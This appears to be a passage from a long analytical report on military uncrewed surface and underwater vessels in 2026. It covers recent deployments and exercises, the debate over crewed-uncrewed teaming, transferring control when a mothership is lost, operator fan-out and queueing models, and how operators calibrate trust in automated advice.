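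If a joint headquarters takes uncrewed boats from a naval unit for an attack, it also needs operators who know how those boats behave, but it may not have taken the Navy's operators too.

The attack also depended partly on crewed forces. US aircraft and ships had been striking the area for some time, and had destroyed coastal radars, air-defence sites and drone launchers. The Maritime Executive's *Video: U.S. Forces Use Unmanned Bomb Boat to Attack Iranian Shipyard* (2026) infers from the daylight timing that the base had become a fairly safe place to try a new weapon. The strike therefore provides little evidence of how the boats would perform against working defences.

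### Division 32 in two exercises

The Navy established Unmanned Surface Vessel Division 32 in January 2026 and staffed it with sailors from a new trade, robotics warfare specialist. The division's most common boat is the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), which is about 16 feet long and has a range of 700 nautical miles at 22 knots.

The division played the enemy at BALTOPS, an annual exercise in the Baltic. In *USVDIV-32 Advances Unmanned Operations With NATO During BALTOPS 2026*, Keenan (2026) describes how the division's GARCs let allied ships practise defending themselves against drone boats. Lieutenant Sarah Weinstein, the division's commanding officer, said a crew's first difficulty was spotting a USV, and the next was working out whether it was coming towards them.

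In a live-fire exercise with two German corvettes and a Finnish frigate, a specialist in an operations centre at Gdynia plotted a GARC's path, and other sailors there watched the boat follow it. These details come from captions in *USVDIV-32 conducts live fire exercise with NATO forces* (2026), published by DVIDS, the US military's media service. This resembles supervised waypoint following, although the captions don't show whether the boat could avoid traffic by itself or how often anyone corrected it.

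At RIMPAC, a multinational exercise around Hawaii, the division drove an explosive-laden GARC into the Peleliu, a decommissioned amphibious assault ship, on 17 July. After others had launched the boat at sea, operators took control from a centre on the island of Kauai, beyond line of sight. They then carried out the transit, identified the target and attacked it, according to EIN Presswire's *USVDIV-32 conducts a live-fire exercise at RIMPAC 2026* (2026), a copy of the Navy's release. The release describes a named sailor as "at the helm".

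TWZ's *Navy's GARC Kamikaze Drone Boat Blew A Hole In Ex-USS Peleliu* (2026) cites an unnamed source who gave a different impression, saying that the boat used a "full autonomy package", Anduril's Lattice software. Both accounts could be true. The software may have steered the boat while the sailor chose the target and decided whether to continue, or the sailor may have steered and used the software only to avoid obstacles. In the first arrangement, the sailor has to notice from a screen that the software is heading for the wrong ship, whereas in the second the sailor has been looking at the target throughout.

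A second GARC filmed the damage from this strike and from later missile hits. The attack boat's operators lost their view when it exploded, so the second boat gave the commander close-up pictures for deciding whether to strike again, and nobody had to go near a burning ship to get them.

At RIMPAC, a USV also entered the flooded well deck of the amphibious ship Essex to deliver 3D-printed supplies, according to U.S. 3rd Fleet (2026). Because a well deck is a narrow dock inside the stern and both vessels are moving, the approach needs close coordination between the USV's controllers and the ship's crew. The 3rd Fleet does not describe how they divided the work.

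### Mines in the Strait of Hormuz

Mine clearance in the Strait of Hormuz may be the most important of these deployments and is one of the least documented. In April 2026 CENTCOM announced that underwater drones would join the effort to clear Iranian mines, after two US destroyers had passed through the strait to begin establishing a safe route. In October the acting navy secretary, Hung Cao, said the Navy had used UUVs to clear the strait without exposing its minehunting ships and crews to Iranian attack. The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* adds that experienced analysts had expected clearance to be impossible until the United States removed Iran's many threats to surface ships. Cao confirmed that clearing the strait would have been impossible without underwater drones.

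The Navy has several systems suited to the work. ExecutiveGov describes a mine countermeasures package in which a USV tows a sonar and a helicopter provides support. It also describes Knifefish, a UUV that can find buried mines. Neither the April announcement nor Cao's remarks, as reported, specify which vehicles worked in the strait, where their operators were, or whether people checked every sonar contact.

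Those details determine how much the success should impress other navies. If operators reviewed all the sonar images after each dive, the vehicles replaced the crews who would have sailed over the mines but not the analysts. If software discarded most of the contacts first, the Navy trusted it with decisions that could sink a ship if they were wrong. Cao's account is strong evidence that UUVs kept people out of danger, but it doesn't establish how much of the searching and judging the vehicles did without help.

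### A companion for a carrier group

On 14 October Cao announced that the strike group of the aircraft carrier Theodore Roosevelt had become the first carrier group to deploy with a large USV. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* reports that the Navy had not identified the vessel or its payload. The strongest candidate is Seahawk, a 145-ton vessel developed by the American defence company Leidos.

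The vessel is very probably Seahawk, based on statements from its maker, Leidos, and an unnamed source. Navy officials had planned since January to send Seahawk with a carrier group. In February, Vice Admiral Brendan McLane said a medium USV would accompany the Roosevelt as an experiment in tailoring forces to a mission, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy to experiment with tailored force pairing with Theodore Roosevelt deployment* (2026). Leidos announced in September that Seahawk was operating with the group. After Cao's announcement, a person familiar with the ship identified it as Seahawk, according to The Straits Times' *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (2026), a Bloomberg report.

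The reports conflict on smaller points. The Straits Times says the group left San Diego in late September, while The Maritime Executive says it left on 8 October. The Bloomberg report says the Roosevelt's personnel operated Seahawk at RIMPAC, but Leidos (2026) says Seahawk's sister vessel, Sea Hunter, was the only medium USV there.

When Cao invited his audience to "imagine having more guns out there", he may have meant future vessels rather than Seahawk, which was unarmed when Leidos delivered it in 2021. Seahawk's main purpose was to carry surveillance equipment and a sonar for tracking submarines. It could help a carrier group considerably by searching well ahead of the crewed ships.

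Training in April offers the best clue to how the work is divided. A robotics specialist from another unit, Division 13, operated Seahawk using a "local teleoperated control system", according to a Navy caption in DVIDS's *Theodore Roosevelt Carrier Strike Group Trains with Unmanned Surface Vessel* (2026). The word "local" suggests that he was aboard Seahawk or nearby rather than in a distant centre. DVIDS also reports that staff of a destroyer squadron trained with the division from aboard the carrier. One plausible arrangement is therefore that the squadron's staff assign the vessel its tasks and the division's specialists control it. The Navy has not disclosed whether it kept this arrangement for the deployment.

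Leidos says Seahawk can plan around restricted areas, avoid collisions and switch to another communications path if the main one fails. The company also says the vessel followed its waypoints without satellite navigation during testing (ExecutiveBiz, *Leidos Seahawk, Sea Hunter Demonstrate Navy Capabilities*, 2026). After RIMPAC, Leidos says, Sea Hunter travelled more than 2,000 nautical miles autonomously from Hawaii to San Diego.

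Uncrewed vessels also create work for the crewed ships that sail with them. In September the Navy released pictures of the destroyer Chafee practising refuelling the USV Seahawk from the destroyer's stern. A USV that can run for months without maintenance still needs fuel, and a destroyer has to hold a steady course while towing the hose.

### Remote control in the Black Sea

Ukraine has much more experience using USVs in combat. The Maritime Executive credits it with developing purpose-built hulls, control from beyond the horizon, and swarming tactics that overwhelm defences. Together with aerial drones and cruise missiles, the boats have kept Russia's fleet out of most of the Black Sea, although Ukraine has almost no crewed warships. TWZ reports that repeated attacks forced Russia to move much of the fleet from Crimea to the Russian mainland.

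Ukrainian operators mostly steer their uncrewed boats remotely, using live video. In 1944 and 1945, the United States secretly developed an earlier radio-controlled boat that carried a 4,000-pound explosive charge. In its first test, it sank a decommissioned freighter in two minutes. The war ended before the boat saw combat, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (2026).

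Remote control lets a person recognise the target, change the plan when a patrol boat appears, and call off an attack on the wrong ship. But it needs a good link until the end of the attack, when jamming is most likely. It also needs at least one attentive operator per boat, so ten boats attacking together need at least ten operators steering at once.

The United States would have to send uncrewed vessels much farther than Ukraine does. Sevastopol, in Crimea, is less than 200 nautical miles from Odesa, or about nine hours at 22 knots. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the US Navy, told a conference in October that uncrewed systems may have proved themselves in Ukraine, but "go try pulling that off" across 5,000 nautical miles of the Pacific. At the same speed, that crossing would take about nine and a half days, or nineteen 12-hour watches of continuous steering. The distance is also seven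 times the range of a GARC and five times that of a Corsair. The Navy would have to carry these boats most of the way on another ship or use larger vessels that navigate by themselves.

This is the main reason the US wants greater autonomy. gCaptain reports that in an earlier test, eight Corsairs worked more than 70 nautical miles offshore for several days, and that the test included operating without communications. Weinstein expects autonomy to keep growing and to give operators more options. In the attack itself, though, US practice may differ less from Ukraine's than the two countries' ambitions suggest, because a Navy sailor still steered the boat that hit the Peleliu. A navy could reasonably use software for the long crossing and a person for the last few miles, if the communications link still works by then.

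### Britain, Australia, NATO and China

Other governments have announced mixed fleets but plan different first uses for them. Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called for a "hybrid" Royal Navy that combines crewed ships and submarines with uncrewed vessels, whose main planned jobs include hunting submarines in the North Atlantic. The equipment is much less advanced than the plan. Kongsberg Maritime and Thales have proposed an uncrewed submarine hunter, the Type 92, for the end of the decade, but Shephard reports that the Royal Navy has not set a requirement or a timeline.

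Australia said in February 2024 that it would acquire six large "optionally crewed" surface vessels to add missiles to its fleet. The navy can keep people aboard them until it trusts the automation or has worked out how to supervise it remotely. In September 2025 the government also ordered a fleet of Ghost Shark UUVs for A$1.7 billion. Anduril builds them in Australia for missions that include surveillance and strikes at long range.

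NATO has concentrated on surveillance. In 2025 its Task Force X, which drew on the experience of Task Force 59, deployed allied uncrewed vessels alongside crewed ships in the Baltic, partly to monitor undersea cables and pipelines. NATO's members supply both the vessels and the operators, so a shared surveillance picture requires agreement on which country controls each vessel and who may see what it records.

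China paraded large UUVs and surface vessels through Beijing in September 2025. The parade is weak evidence of how the Chinese navy uses them at sea, and the government has published little about who would supervise them or how much autonomy they would have.

### The case against teaming

The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, disputes the idea of mixing crewed and uncrewed forces. It ran wargames for the US Navy and concluded that the service should concentrate on operations that use only uncrewed systems. Fabey (2026), in *Analysis indicates US Navy should shift from teaming manned and unmanned force*, quotes Bryan Clark, a senior fellow and retired submarine officer, as saying that teaming concepts "suboptimise both the manned and unmanned components of the team". In his view, the Navy's experiments, including Task Force 59, have mostly treated uncrewed systems as extra sensors,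 decoys or missile carriers for crewed ships.

His clearest example is stealth. An attack submarine working with an uncrewed vehicle can stay hidden only if the vehicle is equally hard to detect. The vehicle also has to travel a long way by itself, because launching it nearby would draw attention to the area. Meeting both demands makes the vehicle complex and expensive. The Navy can then buy only a few and will hesitate to risk them, which removes the main reasons for leaving the crew out.

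Speed poses a similar problem. At the 25 knots the Navy originally asked for, a medium USV would fall 120 nautical miles a day behind a carrier group moving at 30 knots. Either the carrier slows down, which makes it easier to find, or the USV has to be faster and costs more. A boat designed to attack without an escort can be slow, cheap and numerous.

The wargames' value as evidence depends on their assumptions, such as how often communications failed and which losses the players would accept. Clark said in July that Hudson expected to release the results and a full report in the third quarter of 2026. The stealth argument doesn't depend on those assumptions. It is convincing for submarines but much weaker for a carrier group, which is already conspicuous.

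Clark acknowledges that a medium USV could carry additional missiles for a carrier group. This is one of the best reasons for teaming, because the crewed ship can find the target and decide whether to fire while the USV supplies more missiles. Baird Maritime's *Autonomous missile platform tested during US Navy exercise* describes how a 20-metre Saildrone vessel at RIMPAC launched two missiles at a stand-in for a fast boat. It fired in coordination with the Roosevelt group, using target data received through a Navy remote engagement system. The test supports the idea that a small vessel can launch weapons for a larger force, but the firing was arranged and no enemy was trying to break the link.

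In *Prototype Warfare* (The Maritime Executive, 2026), Josh Richards makes a different case, arguing that a 2,500-mile voyage demonstrates only engineering. Repeatedly deploying a vessel alongside destroyers, supply ships and Marines, he argues, begins to teach commanders how to use it when communications degrade. Sailors may also discover that the Navy has asked industry for the wrong thing. His argument supports teaming as a way to learn, even for a navy that eventually sends some uncrewed vessels out alone.

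The deployments mostly favour teaming, although they were not a fair comparison. Off Oman, an uncrewed boat took the aircrew out of danger and a helicopter completed the rescue. The boats at Bandar Abbas attacked without an escort, but only after air strikes had weakened the defences. The USV that was towed in 2022 is evidence both for and against teaming, because it needed a crewed ship to recover it, and that ship had to leave its other tasks.

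A sensible policy would decide by mission whether uncrewed vessels sail alone or with crewed ships. They could attack or lay decoys alone where the Navy can accept losing them, and could accompany crewed ships where the work needs protection, repair or frequent human judgement. Clark's position seems partly compatible with this. He told Breaking Defense that the Roosevelt deployment showed medium USVs had made progress, and that the Navy wanted them to supplement its main forces.

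### If the controlling ship is lost

A carrier group that depends on USVs also needs to know who takes charge of them if an enemy sinks or disables the ship controlling them. Shephard raised this question after the Roosevelt deployment, and it remains unsettled.

Losing the crewed ship that controls an uncrewed vessel is worse than losing the communications link between them. If the ship sinks, the operators, their consoles and their understanding of the situation may all be lost at once, whereas after a link failure the operators still know the vessel's orders and can try another channel. Seahawk's alternative communications paths would not help if they all led to the same ship.

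Control of the vessel and command over it can also be in different places. In the April training, the destroyer squadron's staff were aboard the carrier while a specialist ran Seahawk from a local control system. Losing the carrier in such an arrangement would leave the operator able to steer but in need of a new commander, while losing the operator's station would leave the commander with no way to carry out the plan. Navies have long-standing rules for passing command to the next senior officer, but that officer's ship may lack a suitable console, encryption keys for the vessel and a trained operator.

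Suppose a destroyer controlling two USVs stops transmitting. The USVs' software cannot determine whether the destroyer has sunk, has a broken antenna, or has gone silent to avoid detection. If a second destroyer automatically takes over after ten minutes and the first starts transmitting again after twelve, both may send orders and could direct the same USV to turn in opposite directions.

Designers can prevent this by making each vessel accept only one controller at a time. The first ship must then release control before another can take it, which is impossible if the first ship has sunk. Someone therefore needs the power to override the first controller, and the vessel must be able to verify that the override is genuine, or an enemy could use the same procedure to capture it.

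A second warship is a natural choice to take over control because it is nearby and can use short-range radio. But its crew may be fighting off the same attack, picking up survivors or already supervising other uncrewed vessels. Staff at a shore centre are safer and less distracted. The Kauai operators controlled a boat beyond the horizon from shore in an exercise, but a shore centre normally depends on satellites or long-range radio, which an enemy may attack at the same time as the first ship.

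The vessel could also follow its lost-link plan, which needs a fixed meeting point or a second ship in case the mothership has sunk. Transferring control of an armed vessel is harder, because the successor may be technically able to fire without having the legal authority to do so. The safest default is for the weapon to lock when control changes and stay locked until the new commander gives a fresh order.

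Besides a working link, any successor would need to know where the vessel is, what it has been told to do, which faults it has and whether it is following another ship. If the controlling ship sends this information to its successor every few minutes, a sudden loss of control leaves the successor missing only the latest changes. But every transmission gives the enemy another chance to find the ship, so a group trying to hide may have to send updates less often, and the successor would then start with older information.

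## How many vessels one operator can supervise

Much of what navies hope to save with uncrewed vessels depends on one person supervising several of them. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood used the title term for the number of robots one person can operate, and researchers now apply it to vehicles of all kinds.

In practice, the number of vessels each operator supervises is still close to one. *Scaling the Uncrewed Fleet* (Gilissen, 2026) describes an offshore industry only beginning to move from one vessel per operator to several. After one RIMPAC exercise, Navy officials told Defense Daily that they intended to go beyond one USV per crewed ship but had not yet practised doing so.

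### The fan-out formula

Fan-out depends on two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a vessel performs acceptably with nobody attending to it. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to get it working acceptably again, which includes finding out what is wrong. The basic formula is:

FO = NT/IT + 1

If a vessel runs for 10 minutes unattended and then needs 2 minutes of attention, the operator can serve five other vessels during those 10 minutes, so the fan-out is six.

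Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, point out what this takes for granted. Vessels must never need help at the same moment, and the operator must never be idle while one needs help or attend to the wrong one. Since nobody works like that, Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time a vessel spends waiting (WT):

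FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

With an average wait of 1.5 minutes, the formula gives 10/3.5 + 1, or about 3.9, for the same vessels, which is about two fewer than with no wait. Vessels wait partly because the operator is busy with another vessel and partly because the operator hasn't noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell treat even the second formula as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many vehicles a person can actually control.

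Neglect time also depends on where the vessel is. MarineLink's *MARTAC T38 USV Completes 8-Day Autonomous Mission Offshore* reports a claim by the American boatbuilder MARTAC that one of its 38-foot boats spent eight days off California without an escort, averaging just over 4 knots. The same boat at 30 knots in a busy strait might need its operator every few minutes. Fan-out measured in open water is therefore a poor guide to how many vessels one operator can supervise in a harbour.

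### Why averages mislead

Suppose each vessel requests its operator's attention four times an hour and each request takes three minutes to handle. A vessel then runs for 12 minutes between requests, and the basic formula gives a fan-out of 12/3 + 1, or five. But five vessels make 20 requests an hour, which take up all 60 minutes. The operator could keep up only if each request arrived just as the previous one ended.

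Real calls bunch together, and the simplest model of this is a single-server queue with the operator as the server. If the operator is busy for a share ρ of the time, a call waits IT × ρ/(1 − ρ) on average before the operator answers.

| Vessels | Share of time the operator is busy | Mean wait | Calls that wait more than 4 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 2 min | 18% |
| 3 | 60% | 4.5 min | 35% |
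| 4 | 80% | 12 min | 61% |
| 5 | 100% | Keeps growing | Nearly all, eventually |

In the earlier encounter, the ships were eight minutes from closest approach, and the alert, the operator's response and the turn took four of those minutes. If a call waits more than four minutes, the turn comes after the ships have already passed or collided. With three vessels, about a third of calls like this one would wait that long (last column). Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which operators who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse, and this operator exceeds 70% when a fourth vessel is added to three.

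The model assumes that calls arrive at random and independently of each other, that most are short and a few are long, and that the operator answers them in order. It also assumes that a vessel waiting for help keeps making new calls at the same rate, which overstates the waits in a small fleet. If a waiting vessel makes no further calls, the mean wait drops from 12 minutes to about two for four vessels, and is about three minutes for five. Actual waits probably fall between the two estimates. A boat that has stopped with an overheated engine is unlikely to need help with anything else, but one that keeps moving can meet a second ship while its operator is still busy elsewhere.

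Operators can also take urgent calls first, which shortens the wait for a collision warning but lengthens it for routine calls. This works only if the software ranks the calls correctly. If the vessels handle urgent collision avoidance themselves, the remaining calls can usually wait. A survey boat that stops safely for 12 minutes while waiting for its operator loses only that time, so the operator could reasonably supervise several more like it.

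### Experiments with vessels

The most direct test comes from a US Navy laboratory study, *Unmanned Surface Vehicle Human-Computer Interface for Amphibious Operations* (Osga, McWilliams and colleagues, 2013). The study gave 32 enlisted sailors either one or two simulated USVs to take from a ship to an operating area. On the way, the sailors had to report contacts, respond to alarms and avoid other boats.

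With the existing console, sailors supervising two USVs did significantly worse on every kind of task than sailors supervising one. Those with two responded correctly to half of the collision threats and to either 33% or 38% of the alarms (Osga and colleagues give both figures). A redesigned console with spoken alerts later raised the share of alarms handled correctly with two USVs to 95%.

Collision avoidance also improved, but the sailors still missed half of the difficult threats, which they had to spot on video without a warning from radar or other sensors. They missed none when they had both video and a sensor warning. Osga and colleagues conclude that operators may need better sensors and obstacle avoidance on the boats before they can safely run several at once in cluttered water.

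Only four sailors used one USV with the old console and only six used two, and the analysis pooled their responses as if each were independent. This makes the results look more certain than they are, although the drop was large. The sailors also did most of the traffic avoidance themselves, so the experiment is better evidence about remote control than about vessels that avoid traffic on their own.

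In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and Cheng (2024) used a simulator to study ships with more autonomy. Gamers and navigators supervised one or three vessels and had 20 or 60 seconds to act when something went wrong. They performed worse with three vessels, with less time, and without decision-support software. Neither group did better overall. Even the 60-second limit is half the mean wait for two vessels in the table above.

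Evidence about larger fleets is scarce. A student thesis, *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, notes this scarcity and describes an exploratory study with fleets of one, three and six vessels. The study had 13 participants across the three groups, so it could detect only a large difference.

In October 2024, the University of New Hampshire and NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, ran two DriX boats together in a civilian survey of the Gulf of Maine, controlling them from a centre ashore. According to NOAA's *2024 Dual DriX Project* (2024), a trained operator always monitored the boats and sometimes piloted them. The team kept two pilots on duty for the two boats, so it did not try having one operator supervise both.

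An encounter described in slides published by NOAA (2025) suggests how much work supervising even one boat can involve. The team had switched off automatic obstacle avoidance to keep the boat on its survey line. Its operator was dodging lobster-pot floats by eye while also keeping the log, guiding a co-pilot and listening to the surveyors. The crew of a ship about a kilometre away warned of a working lobster boat. Staff in the control centre were still discussing what to do and didn't answer at once, so the ship's crew switched obstacle avoidance back on. This added to the confusion, and the control centre staff then steered the boat clear manually.

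A single boat occupied several people, and for a while they didn't agree on who controlled it. *User Interface and Watchstation Improvements Required for Multi-vehicle USV Operations* (Schmidt and Bergeron, 2025) lists operators' mental load among the things the mission set out to test.

### Experiments with aircraft

Simulations of uncrewed aircraft have used larger numbers. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which one operator controlled one to 12 aircraft, with varying amounts of automation.

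In one experiment, 12 participants, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated aircraft attacking targets. Unexpected events made them replan seven times in one half-hour session and 13 times in another. Each participant had one of four levels of help, ranging from a table of times and targets to software that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

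Cummings and Mitchell measured three kinds of wait. On average, an aircraft waited 82 seconds while the operator worked on its problem, 35 seconds while the operator finished with another aircraft, and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed that it needed help. Including these waits in the formula reduced the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, with the smallest reduction for the most automated version. The queue table leaves out the longest of these waits because it assumes that the operator notices every call for help.

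One level of help highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended ways to spread out the work. Participants who had it became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft, and their aircraft spent as long in the queue as those of participants who had only the table.

Only three people used each level, and the simulation ran several times faster than real time, so these numbers should not be used directly in planning for boats. The finding about unnoticed problems is more likely to apply at sea, because an operator supervising several vessels also has to divide their attention.

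### Three boats and one operator

A demonstration organised by the US Joint Staff appears to show a much better ratio. MarineLink's opinion column *When it Comes to Autonomous Boats* reports that one operator directed three MARTAC boats to swarm a target. The Joint Staff does not seem to have published its own account.

Ocean News' *The US Navy Breaks New Ground with USV Autonomy* reports that the boats zigzagged between waypoints while software from TurbineOne looked for vessels acting as threats. When the software identified one, the boats manoeuvred as a swarm to simulate a response.

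The column describes the operator as either in the loop or on the loop, which would be very different jobs for someone supervising three boats. It also gives no figures for interventions, missed contacts or the length of the run.

Supervising three boats attacking one target is also closer to one task than to three, because the operator has one goal and one scene to follow. Someone supervising boats in three different harbours has three of each. The demonstration is reasonable evidence that one person can give a group order to three boats, but weak evidence that the same person could cope if one boat had an engine fault, another lost its link and the third met a ferry.

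### Groups, plays and swarms

Group orders are still one of the best ways to raise fan-out. Nehme and Cummings describe how operators simplify their work by mentally grouping vehicles that have similar abilities or tasks, or that work in the same area. An operator with six boats around a harbour might think of them as a northern and a southern group, and so have only two things to track.

A "play" turns a rehearsed group manoeuvre into a single order, as in team sports. The order "screen the carrier" could set the positions, speeds and permitted responses of six boats. This cuts interaction time because the operator gives one order instead of six, but somebody has to design and test the play beforehand.

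Software can also schedule routine calls, though not unexpected ones. If three vessels each need a three-minute check every 15 minutes, the software can start the checks five minutes apart so that none has to wait. Cummings and Mitchell's experiment is a good reason to let the software do this by itself instead of asking the operator to improve the timetable.

Swarm control treats all the vessels as a single group. The operator sets one goal, such as searching an area, and the vessels divide the work among themselves. Adding ten more vessels hardly changes the time needed to give an order, so the fan-out formula is of little use.

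The operator's difficulty is now understanding what the swarm is doing. If 20 vessels slow down together, the operator has to work out whether one of them has a fault, they have run into fishing nets, or the software slowed them for a good reason. Taking one vessel out of the swarm to inspect it may also change the tasks of the other 19. Cummings, How and colleagues note in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* that automated planners allocate work faster than people but can be brittle when something unforeseen happens. Frizell and Weir advise against giving operators this kind of monitoring job, and here the operator would have an entire swarm to take over.

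Navantia Australia says its Omatha software lets one operator control more platforms without a heavier workload, according to Defence Connect. Larger fleets can still increase the mental demands on operators, and poor communications make control harder, according to the same article.

### Mixed tasks and simultaneous emergencies

An operator who switches from a sonar search to an interception needs time to recall a different vessel, set of limits and goal. Nehme and Cummings call this delay a switch cost. In their simulation, a mixed fleet could still do better than a uniform one if it left the operator less busy, for instance because some vessels seldom needed help.

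Simultaneous emergencies are worse because they violate the assumption that calls are independent. Fog, jamming or a fishing fleet can affect every vessel in an area at the same time. If four vessels call at once and each needs three minutes, the last one waits nine minutes, even if the operator was idle beforehand. Jamming can also make each call longer. If it lengthens the average call from three minutes to four, four vessels produce 64 minutes of work an hour.

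*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) gives some idea of the operator's workload from an online experiment with small drones. Participants reported a median workload of 66 and 72.5 in two simpler scenarios, and 86 and 84.5 in two scenarios where several events coincided. At least one drone also responded incorrectly in the harder scenarios, so the fault may have caused some of the extra workload.

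The review *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018) reports that people also perform badly with too little to do, so giving each operator fewer vessels is only a partial solution. It might be better for one person to supervise several vessels in quiet water and for a second operator to join before the vessels enter a strait or an area where an enemy is likely to jam them.

### The people a ratio leaves out

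An operator-to-vessel ratio counts only the people at the controls at one moment. In the DriX survey that ratio was one to one, but the control centre ran around the clock, so a typical week needed six pilots, three surveyors and two supervisors, according to the NOAA slides. Two contractors and a technician looked after the boats from a harbour at Provincetown, which brought the total to 14 people for two boats, excluding trainees. The full project list, which also included data processors and software developers, had 31 names.

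Doubling the fan-out, so that one pilot watched both boats, would have cut three pilots from the team of 14, a reduction of about a fifth. Each further vessel per pilot reduces staffing by less, and extra boats need extra maintenance.

The operators and technicians for vessels deployed from a warship have to live aboard it, according to the MarineLink column, and each of them needs a bunk and meals and adds to the administrative work.

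Maintainers are most needed when something breaks. During the survey, one DriX's engine stopped. The staff ashore could not see that it had jammed mechanically, and further attempts to start it would have destroyed the transmission. They could predict where the currents would carry the boat over the next 18 hours, but they still needed people at sea to recover it.

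## What operators are shown and when they trust it

People who supervise a machine remotely can judge it only by what their screens show. The staff supervising the DriX, for example, couldn't see that its engine had jammed. A warfare officer has the same problem with a software agent, even though its display is within arm's reach.

### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Researchers call it misuse, or over-reliance, when an operator accepts wrong advice, such as when an officer fires on an airliner that an air-defence agent has mistaken for a missile. They call it disuse, or under-reliance, when an operator rejects correct advice, such as when an officer ignores a real alarm after the agent has raised three false ones that morning.

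An operator's trust in an agent, meaning what they believe about it, can differ from their reliance on it, meaning what they do. An officer with ten seconds left may follow an agent they doubt because they have no time to do anything else. An officer may also double-check an agent they trust because a mistake could sink the ship. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, note that reliance also depends on the risk of the decision and on how well the operator could do the task unaided.

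An operator's trust in a system should match its reliability in the current conditions, because its average reliability can be misleading. Suppose a sonar classifier is right 95% of the time over sand and 60% of the time among boulders. An operator who knows only that it averages about 78% will check its results too often over sand and too rarely among boulders.

It helps operators to know what the software depends on. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence research organisation, describes a robot that finds emergencies by combining satellite images with data from ground sensors. An operator who knows this also knows to take over if someone interferes with the ground sensors. Similarly, an operator who knows that a USV gets its position only from satellites can stop trusting that position where an enemy is sending false signals.

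### When most alerts are false

Trust is especially hard to calibrate when the software is looking for something rare. Suppose it examines 1,000 seabed contacts, 10 of them mines, and flags 90% of the mines and 5% of the harmless objects. That gives 9 true alerts and about 50 false ones (5% of 990), so only about 15% of the alerts are correct.

The same software is right about 95% of all the contacts, because it correctly leaves some 940 harmless ones unmarked. Its manufacturer could advertise 95% accuracy while its operator finds that 85% of alerts are false, and both would be correct. The share of alerts that are mines also changes from place to place:

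| 1,000 contacts | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mines, 5% false-alarm rate | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 100 mines, 5% false-alarm rate | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 10 mines, 1% false-alarm rate | 9 | 10 | 48% |
| 10 mines, 15% false-alarm rate (a rocky seabed, say) | 9 | 149 | 6% |

The software performs identically in the first two rows, but an alert in the second is far more likely to indicate a real mine because the area has more mines.

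If each check with a remotely operated vehicle takes half an hour, the 59 alerts in the first row take about 30 hours to check, including 25 hours on harmless objects. If the operator checks them in random order, there is about a one in six chance that the first ten are all harmless. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft summarise theories in which people examine information more closely when they expect it to be worth the effort. By those theories, an operator who has spent five hours checking harmless objects will be less willing to check the eleventh alert properly. An operator who skips every other alert will leave about half of the nine marked mines unexamined, in addition to the one the software missed.

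The operator is right to doubt each alert, but each is still worth checking. With a 15% chance of a mine, a half-hour check is worthwhile if leaving a mine in place would do more harm than losing about three and a quarter hours of work. A mine that sinks a ship does vastly more harm than that. A display could help by showing the expected share of true alerts for the area, so that the operator sees a run of rocks as normal rather than as a sign that the software is broken.

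### What a transparent agent shows

Transparency is how far a system shows its operator its goals, reasoning, expected results and uncertainty. The most widely used model of it comes from a 2014 US Army Research Laboratory report by Chen and colleagues. Their Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT, applies Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to the agent itself. The table uses the earlier example of a missile attack near a shoal:

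| SAT level | What the operator should learn | Possible message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's state, goal and proposed action | "Missile inbound. Turn to port, then fire." |
| 2 | Its reasons, constraints and trade-offs | "No clear line of fire on this course. Shoal to port." |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how sure it is | "90% chance of stopping the missile, 4% chance of grounding. Depths are from an old survey." |

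Chen and colleagues don't require every display to show all three levels. According to Bhaskara's review, they suggested that an operator short of time might need only the proposed action and its projected outcome. That would suit an officer with 35 seconds to decide, but nobody had tested it by the time of the review.

Level 3 also combines predictions with their uncertainty, and the two can have different effects. In an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, which Bhaskara reviews, participants monitored a robot that accompanied soldiers. They understood the situation better when the display included the robot's predictions, but it was unclear whether this benefit remained when the display also showed how uncertain those predictions were.

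### Choosing plans for mixed vehicles

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a first plan and a backup. The first plan was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's intent. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. The simplest showed only the plan, the second added the agent's reasons, and the third also showed what the agent was unsure of, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

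Bhaskara gives the results for the two fuller displays and the gains over the simplest one, which imply the following:

| Display | Good plans accepted | Bad plans rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

The reasons helped with both kinds of decision, while the uncertainty helped mainly with rejecting bad plans. Participants took no longer and reported no heavier workload. This is some of the best evidence for transparency, but each participant saw only three bad plans per display, so missing one lowered that person's score by 33 percentage points. The agent was also wrong three times in eight, which gave participants an unusually good reason to check it.

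### The Australian experiments

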